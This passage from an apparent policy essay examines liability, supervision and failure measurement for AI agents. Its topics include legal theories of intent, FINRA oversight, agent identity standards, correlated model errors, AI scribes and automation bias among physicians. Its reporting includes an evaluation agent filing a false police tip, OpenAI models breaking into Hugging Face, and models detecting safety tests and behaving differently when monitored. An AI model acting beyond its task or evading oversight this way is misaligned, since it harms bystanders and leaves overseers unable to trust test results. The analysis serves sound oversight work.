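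We learn more about supervision from the delay than from the tip. A human tester would have remembered sending the tip, might have mentioned it to a colleague, and could have answered questions about it. Because an agent sent it, Anthropic had to find it in its own records, and how soon it did so depended on when somebody looked. Anthropic started reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, five days after the tip, but did not find the tip for another two months. An earlier Anthropic security incident, which began in April, also went unnoticed for roughly three months, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress.

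Anthropic shut down the testing process, added a validation step and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. These measures serve the same purpose as disciplining a person, and cutting off access is more dependable than a reprimand. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosures prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems.

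Pennsylvania's offence of giving false tips is worded for human liars. As reproduced by FindLaw, the statute covers a person who gives police false information "knowingly" and with intent to implicate someone else. It also covers anyone who "pretends" to have information about an offence "when he knows he has no information". The second version closely resembles what the model did. But a model is not a person in law, and the drafters never had to consider whether it "knows" anything. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the tip in July, so a court would have no employee's knowledge to attribute to the company.

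### Judging the conduct without the intention

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that much of the law makes liability depend on intent. Current AI agents do not have intentions in the way people do, so a company might escape liability by using one. Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards, which look at what an actor did and what risks it created, regardless of what the actor intended.

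The law already has several standards that don't require proof of what someone actually intended. Courts can presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, or require reasonable care. Under strict liability, someone is liable for harm even if they were careful, as the maker of a defective product often is. Ayres and Balkin regard the people who design, deploy and use AI as "the real parties in interest", so holding an AI agent to a standard of care means holding those people to it.

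For defamation, they would compare the program to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. Rules that require proof of deliberate or reckless falsehood exist so that fear doesn't keep people from discussing public issues, and a program doesn't feel that fear. For copyright, they would ask whether a company had taken reasonable steps to reduce infringement across all its system's outputs.

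Applied to the Philadelphia tip, their approach shifts the question from what Claude knew to how careful Anthropic was. It was foreseeable that a model performing invented tasks on random live websites would eventually reach a form with real consequences. A court could ask whether a careful company would have blocked submissions, or at least read the records before ten weeks had passed. Documents and testimony could answer those questions. But a civil negligence claim usually requires harm, and a tip in a spam folder caused very little. The police would probably still have had no remedy, so a duty to detect and report such incidents would have to come from outside negligence law.

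A second difficulty is that the seriousness of a wrong often depends on intent. Fraud carries a prison sentence because the fraudster deceived someone on purpose, and it would be harsh to convict a shopkeeper of fraud because a purchased chatbot invented a discount. The objective approach therefore works better for damages, fines and product rules than for crimes that carry real stigma. Since defamation and copyright claims are mostly civil, this objection largely does not apply to the professors' examples.

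It is also unclear what reasonable care requires when the technology changes every few months. In *Walters*, the judge applied an objective standard as well as the subjective one, and OpenAI still won. Responsibility may be split between the company that trained the model, the one that built the agent and the one that deployed it, and each can blame the others. Making the deploying firm strictly liable would spare the victim from having to work out which company was at fault, but that firm may be a small business that cannot inspect the model and has signed away its right to recover its losses from the supplier.

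Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep the intent requirements and find a way to meet them. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted towards goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. The law firm Jones Walker explains that they separate who should answer for an AI system's conduct from whether the system is a legal person, which they don't think it needs to be. This approach would let existing offences apply to AI without being rewritten, but it would also make the outcome depend on what a model was doing when it wrote a sentence. Anthropic thinks that Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, and admits that its view may change. Experts could disagree about that, and resolving it would not help the police establish whether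 the company had been careful.

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), proposes designing AI agents to refuse actions that would be illegal if a human performed them. Such an agent might have left the tip form alone even though its instructions did not mention forms. Such a refusal would be better than suing afterwards, but it requires training that works reliably, and Anthropic has acknowledged that training alone is not yet enough.

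Courts may not settle these questions soon, partly because victims do not always sue. After OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, its head wanted a way to hold companies like OpenAI accountable but was not planning legal action at the time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

In her abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan explains why the lack of a responsible individual matters. The law has recognised nonhuman persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years, but it has always acted on them through human officeholders whom it can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". With an AI agent, there may be no identifiable human in that position. Granting the agent legal personhood would not provide one, but requiring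 the firm to name someone in advance would.

### Registered people at securities firms

American brokerage firms have worked under such a rule for decades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, requires people who sell securities to register, pass examinations and disclose past misconduct. Investors can look up much of their record online. The firm must assign each registered person to a supervisor who also holds a suitable registration. FINRA can fine or suspend individuals, or bar them from the industry, so misconduct can end a broker's career.

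Much of the regulation of US brokers depends on who is acting. FINRA's by-laws define an "associated person" of a firm mainly as a natural person (a human being). An AI agent that recommends shares cannot sit the qualifying examination, and the firm's duty to assign a supervisor to each registered person does not cover it. Other rules depend on the activity. FINRA's Rule 3110 also requires written procedures for each type of business a firm conducts, and a registered principal (a senior, specially qualified person) must review the firm's securities transactions. The federal duty to recommend only what is in a retail customer's best interest applies to the firm as well as to individual brokers. A customer advised by an AI agent is therefore still protected by the firm's duty and the principal's review, but not by the examination or a broker's fear of being barred.

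Rule 3110 also requires procedures that stop supervisors from supervising their own activities, with an exception for some very small firms. This separation of duties has the same weakness as the payment policy. A firm could use one model both to draft recommendations and to screen them for problems. A principal who relied on that screening would be supervising someone else's work, as the rule requires, but the model would in effect be checking its own output. If the principal merely signed, they would be in a similar position to Utah's named prescriber.

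FINRA told firms in 2024 that its rules are technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, also discussed AI agents. FINRA warned that agents may act without a person's approval or exceed the authority the user meant to give them. Their many steps can also make a result hard to trace, it said, and a general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge securities work requires. It suggested that firms consider monitoring which systems an agent can reach, recording its actions, deciding where a human must step in, and restricting what it can do.

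These suggestions address an agent's likely failures much better than an examination would. They are not new rules, though, and FINRA left firms to decide how much human involvement is enough. A firm could reasonably start by naming a registered principal for each agent who has the power to stop it and enough time to read its records.

### Knowing which agent acted, and for whom

Naming a responsible person is useful only if the firm can tell which agent acted. Many companies let software share a login or use an employee's. If an agent makes a payment through an employee's login, the log attributes the payment to the employee. In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on this problem, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments until April. The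 paper proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to AI agents, so that each agent has its own identity, receives only the access it needs and leaves a record linking its actions to the person who authorised them. NIST also announced a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in February.

Singapore's government had published a governance framework for AI agents in January. It recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to a responsible user or department, and giving an agent that acts for someone no more access than that person has. The access limit would stop a junior clerk from using an agent to approve what the clerk could not. Neither measure would make the two payment agents independent of each other, because they could have distinct identities and still run on the same model. That would also require the identity record to include the underlying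 model and the payment policy to refer to it.

An agent's identity also matters to outsiders. The Philadelphia police received a tip with the name and contact fields empty, and could not tell that it came from a machine. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a group working on cryptographic signatures that would let websites recognise automated visitors. A police department could then hold tips from software for a separate check, and would know which company to call.

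## Comparing how AI systems and people fail

A website operator who can identify an AI agent still doesn't know what that agent is likely to get wrong. Anyone who sets a check needs a failure profile, which describes how often a person or system fails, on which cases, with what warning, and whether others fail on the same cases. Employers have a rough profile of people from experience. They expect more mistakes from new staff and at the end of a long shift, and they know which tasks confuse everyone. Nobody has that experience with a model that came out last month, so someone has to measure how it fails.

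### How to write a failure profile

A hospital might consider buying an AI scribe, software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note. It would first collect recordings of real visits, including difficult ones, such as those with a crying toddler or a patient with six complaints. The scribe and several clinicians would write notes from the same recordings, and graders would score the notes without knowing who wrote them. The clinicians should have no more time than on a normal day, since extra time would set an unfairly high standard. If the scribe makes an error in 8% of notes, the hospital needs the clinicians' error rate to judge whether 8% is a reason to buy the software or reject it.

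The error rate is one of eight things to measure:

| Part of the profile | What to measure for the scribe | Human baseline on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Errors per note, and the share of notes with at least one | The same counts for the clinicians' notes |
| Severity | The harm each error could do if nobody corrected it | The same scale and the same raters |
| Clustering by topic | The error rate for each kind of visit, such as children, noisy rooms or strong accents | Which visits the clinicians get wrong |
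| Warning signs | Whether the scribe marks doubtful passages, and how often those are the wrong ones | How often clinicians write "unclear" where they would otherwise have erred |
| Stability under rewording | Whether the facts change when the hospital repeats the run or rephrases its instructions | Whether a clinician who writes the note again weeks later records the same facts |
| Response to deliberate manipulation | How often planted tricks work, such as a hidden instruction in a referral letter | How often the same letter, or a caller posing as a colleague, fools staff |
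| Overlap with other checkers | The share of the scribe's errors that the intended checker also misses | The share of one clinician's errors that a second clinician misses |
| Change after an update | Which notes went from right to wrong, and from wrong to right | How a new member of staff does on the same visits |

Counting errors without weighing their severity can rank systems in the wrong order. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of conversations about stroke care, OpenAI's o3 hallucinated nine times but made no critical mistakes, while Qwen3-Max hallucinated once and made two critical mistakes. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) had doctors rate the severity of each error in notes from seven scribes, then combined the ratings into linear and exponential scores. A few trivial errors can outweigh a dangerous one in a linear score,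 but it takes many more to do so in an exponential score. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a simpler scheme that a busy hospital could copy. Physicians in a two-month pilot checked 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

Judging an update requires comparing outputs case by case, because an average can hide new failures. If an update corrects 30 notes in 1,000 and introduces errors into 10 others, the error rate falls by two percentage points, but physicians face 10 mistakes they have learned not to expect. Newer models also aren't better in every respect. In the stroke test, GLM-5.1 produced no hallucinations and GLM-5.2 produced two, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

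### Do AI mistakes come at random?

Schneier and Sanders argued in January 2025 that AI mistakes differ from human ones mainly in their weirdness. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, and these mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, which is why casinos rotate their dealers. When they lack the knowledge to answer a question, they often say "I don't know". Language models, Schneier and Sanders argued, make errors that are scattered across subjects and state them as confidently as correct answers.

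Schneier and Sanders qualified this comparison themselves. Rewording a question slightly can change a model's answer, but pollsters know the same is true of people. Models tend to give familiar names when a question calls for an obscure one, much as people answer with whatever comes to mind first. Some models miss facts in the middle of a long document, although training on such documents had already begun to help.

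The claim about scatter has held up worst. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models did very well on science trivia but averaged only 58.6% on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. AI scribes have weak spots too. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits, in which the notes were of similar quality for adults but the AI's were worse for children. A hospital that looked only at average quality might miss that difference.

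Schneier and Sanders's claim is more plausible if it means that people can't easily guess where a model will fail. The accounting system imagined earlier misclassified repairs that involved a new part, which an accountant would have little trouble classifying. An organisation therefore has to find the clusters of errors by breaking results down in many ways, including some that would seem pointless when checking a person's work, such as by invoice layout.

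Safeguards against fatigue also need to change. A model doesn't tire, so its errors aren't reduced by extra checks at the end of a shift or by swapping one copy for another, as a casino swaps dealers. It is better to vary the length of the input, because some models have had trouble with long documents.

### Confidence as a warning sign

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Michael and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and found that average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident, but their confidence rose and fell with their accuracy, which contradicts the claim that they are as confident when wrong as when right.

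The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern, and vanity isn't needed to explain it. It will appear in any judge whose confidence falls less than their accuracy as questions get harder. For example, if accuracy falls from 95% on easy questions to 50% on hard ones, while confidence falls only from 85% to 70%, the judge is underconfident by 10 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 20 points on the hard ones.

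To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given only the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Life tables supply the true probability. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' stated chance of being right was 34%, but the true figure was under 10%. Overall, the five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were almost perfectly calibrated on average (53.5% confident, 54.2% correct). The six ordinary chat models were far too confident (66.5% confident, 52.8% correct).

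Newer models differ just as much. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. GPT-5.6-sol also gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90% or more. A company could correct for confidence that is always 16 points too high, but it can't use confidence to pick out doubtful answers when nearly all answers get similar scores. Schneier and Sanders' description still fits that model rather well.

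Their comparison is also a little generous to people, many of whom give wrong answers without saying "I don't know". In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two models judged their own chances of being right better than the human tester did. One tester is a weak baseline, but the result is a reason to measure how well staff judge their own accuracy, as well as how well the software does. In the same benchmark, newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, so an organisation that relies on a confidence threshold should test it again after each update.

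A model's confidence can be informative even at the limits of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and then attempt 87 of them. When a conjecture it settled was compared with one it didn't, the model had given the settled one a higher chance of success about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers could use confidence ratings this accurate to decide which outputs to check first, but the ratings are far too weak to decide which ones can go unchecked.

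### Asking again and trying to fool it

Schneier and Sanders suggested asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which people would not tolerate for long. This works on mistakes that vary between runs, like Copilot's three investment figures in *Matter of Weber*, but does little about a stable misunderstanding. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each usually repeated it across runs. The sample is tiny and some of the questions may be flawed, but a model that gives the same answer ten times may still be wrong.

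Deliberate manipulation needs its own tests because an attacker looks for the one wording that works. Schneier and Sanders observed that some tricks for getting round a model's safety rules resemble confidence tricks on people, such as pretending to be someone else. Others would not fool a person, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of keyboard characters. Tests based only on staff phishing training will miss the second kind. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. But the experts could still bypass the protections of every system they tested, so a profile should record how much effort an attack takes as well as whether it succeeds.

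### When different models make the same mistake

Correlated errors are errors that two checkers, or many copies of one system, tend to make on the same cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured them across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042. The researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right.

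On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would match a third of the time if they chose at random. They matched 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

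Newer models from different providers still tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested leading models on judging which of two answers was better. Errors by models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The figure for pairs of Google's Gemini models was 0.40, so using a second checker from a different company added almost no independence. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one, which anyone can download, lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the open-weight models were less accurate on this test.

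Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translates correlation into a number that is easier to use. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is:

effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average error correlation)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models. Adding more models like these could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When the models all agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent errors would make that rate 0.02%. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by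 step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of item. The comparison favours people, because the majority view of 100 human annotators defined the right answer, so a misreading shared by most people counts as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) avoids this problem by studying forecasts, which later events prove right or wrong. Errors by three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. This comparison has a different weakness, because the human forecasters answered other questions, but both studies suggest that models' errors overlap much more than people's do.

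Kohli tested whether the errors that models share are just the hard cases, using disagreement among the human annotators as a measure of difficulty. On the main set of items, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved. A reviewer who looks closely only at cases that people find hard would therefore miss many of the shared errors.

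Correlations between pairs of checkers can also understate the risk that all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems and found that all of them missed the same 5.2%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The observed figure is based on 17 of 330 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote among the models, and no rule for choosing the best one for each problem, could have solved those 17, because none of the models answered them correctly. Anyone who plans to rely on several checkers should count such cases directly.

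Even if one model has the right answer, the others can outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote may still be reasonable for someone who doesn't know which model is best. Otherwise, a second check needs to bring in new evidence to be useful, like the phone call to the supplier in the payments example.

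### One fault in many copies

Copies of one model are the extreme case of shared error. If 200 clinics each rely on their own nurse to reconcile medicines, and each nurse independently has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a certain drug, about two clinics will get the drug wrong, and it is practically impossible that all 200 will. If all the clinics use one model that has a 1% chance of the same misunderstanding, the expected number of affected clinics is still two, but the outcome will probably be either none or all 200. The model will look better than the nurses most of the time, but occasionally its error will put every patient on the drug at risk at once.

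The fault is also harder to notice. When two nurses out of 200 do something odd, a pharmacist who sees prescriptions from several clinics may ask why those two differ from the rest. If all the clinics make the same mistake, it looks like normal practice, and a patient who seeks a second opinion across town gets the same wrong answer. But once someone finds the fault, one correction can fix every copy. Slips that vary randomly between runs don't spread this way, so the repeated runs in the profile help show which kind of error an organisation is dealing with.

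Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all 20 firms used the same model, they would pick the same people, and 75% would get none.

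Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, and the result also depends on how the market works. In a second simulation, each firm had one vacancy and each applicant could take one job. When the firms shared a single model, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better because they had more offers to choose from, but firms did worse at hiring the strongest candidates. The first simulation is more relevant to safeguards because an applicant turned away by one careless recruiter can try the next firm, but loses that protection if the next firm runs the same software.

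### Clinicians and AI scribes on the same visits

The US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing their origin. University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in every case. For a patient with acute back pain, the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. Federal Practitioner reports that the gaps were wider for visits with background noise or a speaker in a medical mask.

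*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan et al., 2025) found a much smaller difference between AI and physicians on 97 real visits. Reviewers detected hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and in 20% of the notes that physicians wrote from the same recordings. The physicians' notes scored 4.25 out of 5 overall and the AI's 4.20. The AI notes were more thorough but longer and a little less accurate, and reviewers preferred them by 47% to 39%. Some of the researchers worked for Suki, which makes the scribe. Only one physician in each of the five specialties wrote the comparison notes, so the 20% may reflect those five people as much as physicians in general. The recordings date from October 2024, and scribes have probably improved since then.

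A third comparison favoured the AI. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* covers 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient clinic. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' averaged 34.6. As in the Suki study, the scribe's notes were more thorough and slightly less accurate.

A hospital could find reassuring or alarming figures in this literature but learn little from either about its own clinics, because the tools, visits and people all differed. The human baseline is still very useful, because physicians' notes evidently contain invented details too. Federal Practitioner mentions another study, from 2025, in which five scribes averaged three potentially harmful errors per case. That figure is hard to act on without knowing how many such errors clinicians make.

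The comparisons also leave out what a physician can see in the room, such as a patient wincing, because everyone in the Veterans and Suki studies worked from recordings. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI scribes can document only what someone says aloud, and that omissions are by far their most common error. Draper and colleagues also found mostly omissions. As with AI summaries in an audit, a reader can't tell from the page what is missing, and needs the recording or a good memory of the visit to check.

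### When a model can tell that it is a test

All these measurements assume that the system behaves in the test as it will at work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines advanced models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, mentions a further finding that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

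People also behave differently when they know they are being watched. Drivers slow down near speed cameras, and restaurants clean their kitchens before announced inspections. If the nurses in Westbrook's study were more careful because they were being observed, independent double checks are even rarer in ordinary work than the 1% the observers saw. To get around this, inspectors turn up unannounced or look at records of work people did before they knew about the inspection.

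Similar methods can work for AI. A person notices a stranger with a clipboard, while a model may notice a patient called Jane Test or a database with only six invoices. Realistic cases help, and old cases from the organisation's own files are more realistic than anything a tester is likely to invent. Disguising a test gets harder as models get better at spotting small inconsistencies.

Tests measure some kinds of failure more reliably than others. A clinician who doesn't know that a drug harms the kidneys still won't know it when an examiner is watching, and a model that can't tell a repair from an improvement will probably fail in the test as well. Test results are less trustworthy for conduct that a system could choose to avoid, such as working around a restriction or skipping a tedious step, because the system may avoid it only when it appears to be under test. For those failures, an organisation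 should compare the test results with a sample of live work graded in the same way. If the live error rate is clearly higher, the failure profile should use the live figure.

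## Testing whether a human reviewer closes the gap

Organisations that know an AI system makes mistakes usually respond by having a person approve its output. This is the commonest repair because it brings the output back under a rule made for people. A police officer can vouch for a report that software drafted, and a physician's name can go on a renewal that software decided. Whether the approval protects anyone depends on how many of the system's errors the person catches. The argument that a reviewer will catch enough of them rests on six premises:

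- The reviewer has the information needed to judge the output.
- The reviewer has time to use it.
- The reviewer has the skill to recognise a wrong output.
- The reviewer has the authority to refuse it.
- The reviewer has a reason to refuse it.
- The reviewer's errors differ from the system's.

One false premise can invalidate the whole argument. An excellent physician will miss most errors if given only five seconds per case, or if given all afternoon but no access to the laboratory results. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists several of these premises as common wrong assumptions, including that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have "fitting intentions".

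### When the advice is wrong

The most direct way to test reviewers is to give them wrong advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half had the model's unmodified advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with the unmodified advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. Those averages include the three cases on which everyone had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group was right on about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

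All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Consulting the AI's advice was optional, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The training didn't fully protect them from wrong advice. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, and no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how many of these mistakes physicians would have made anyway.

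That number can be large. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and decided at random when the physicians would see an AI assistant's suggestions. When the assistant was wrong, physicians submitted the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they didn't. Seeing it added about 17 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 55.8% figure alone would therefore overstate automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when evidence against it is available. The assistant helped overall, since the right diagnosis was among the physicians' top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3%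 without. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

The format of the advice matters too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. The radiologists worked alone or with advice from GPT-4, given as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a step-by-step explanation. The step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, while the other two formats made no clear difference. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for the other formats. The model was wrong on different cases in each format, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a list of options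 makes physicians think harder than a single recommendation would.

Showing reviewers the evidence behind an AI's answer can also mislead them. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, physicians who thought none of the sources supported the assistant kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a source did support it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the study did not assign sources at random. But the American exclusion for decision-support software relies on professionals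 reviewing the basis for its advice, and here physicians abandoned right answers more often when that basis seemed sound.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists became less accurate after AI help in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. They adopted an error made by the AI in 12 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so they adopted 10% of its errors. A hospital that wants to know how well its reviewers resist AI errors should use the 10% figure.

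Reviewers do not always learn from experience when to distrust a system. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both groups. Although the physicians saw what happened to each patient, they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated the drug as more effective for the first group. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

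Warnings may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning led people to pick up less of an AI's bias, but the participants were 175 university students with a mean age of 18.5. The Pakistani physicians were warned at much greater length during their training, and the planted errors still misled many of them.

### Time, authority and a reason to refuse

The payments agent imagined earlier handles 3,000 invoices a day. One reviewer working eight hours without a break would have less than ten seconds for each, barely enough to read the amount and the supplier's name. Most experiments give reviewers much more time. The physicians in Pakistan, for example, had 75 minutes for six cases.

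A reviewer has less authority than the policy suggests if approving an output takes one click but refusing it takes a written explanation and a call from a manager.

A reviewer may also have good reasons not to refuse. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock malpractice trials about radiologists who had missed something on a scan. When the radiologist had dismissed a brain bleed that the AI flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient, and 78.7% did so for a missed lung cancer. Jurors were more forgiving when the AI had also missed the problem, or when they learned how often the AI was wrong. A radiologist who is fairly sure that an alarm is false therefore has a reason to order another scan. That may be safer for the radiologist, but it costs money and worries the patient. Later work by the same researchers suggests that double-checking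 the AI's results could lower the legal risk, if doctors can find the time.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the position such a person can end up in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, puts it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the coverage blamed the pilots, although the automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them at the worst moment. Physicians may end up in the same position. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered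 physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the hospital or the regulator.

Blame, however, gives reviewers a reason to check. When Utah protected its named prescriber from discipline, it removed one of the few reasons that physician had to look. The American Medical Association wants laws that shield clinicians when AI products harm patients, and a very broad shield could have the same effect. Elish's objection is strongest when the person had no real chance of preventing the harm. It would be fairer to hold reviewers responsible for errors they had the time and information to catch, and the organisation responsible for the rest. This would also give the organisation a reason to allow reviewers enough time.

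### Whether reviewers and systems make different mistakes

Reviewers can help most when they are right about the cases the system gets wrong. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. A formula merged the ranked lists of diagnoses, giving more weight to sources that had been more accurate. The mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time.

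That is good evidence for keeping people involved, but these physicians made their diagnoses without seeing the models' answers. A reviewer normally sees the model's answer before making a judgment, like a second nurse who hears the dose before checking it.

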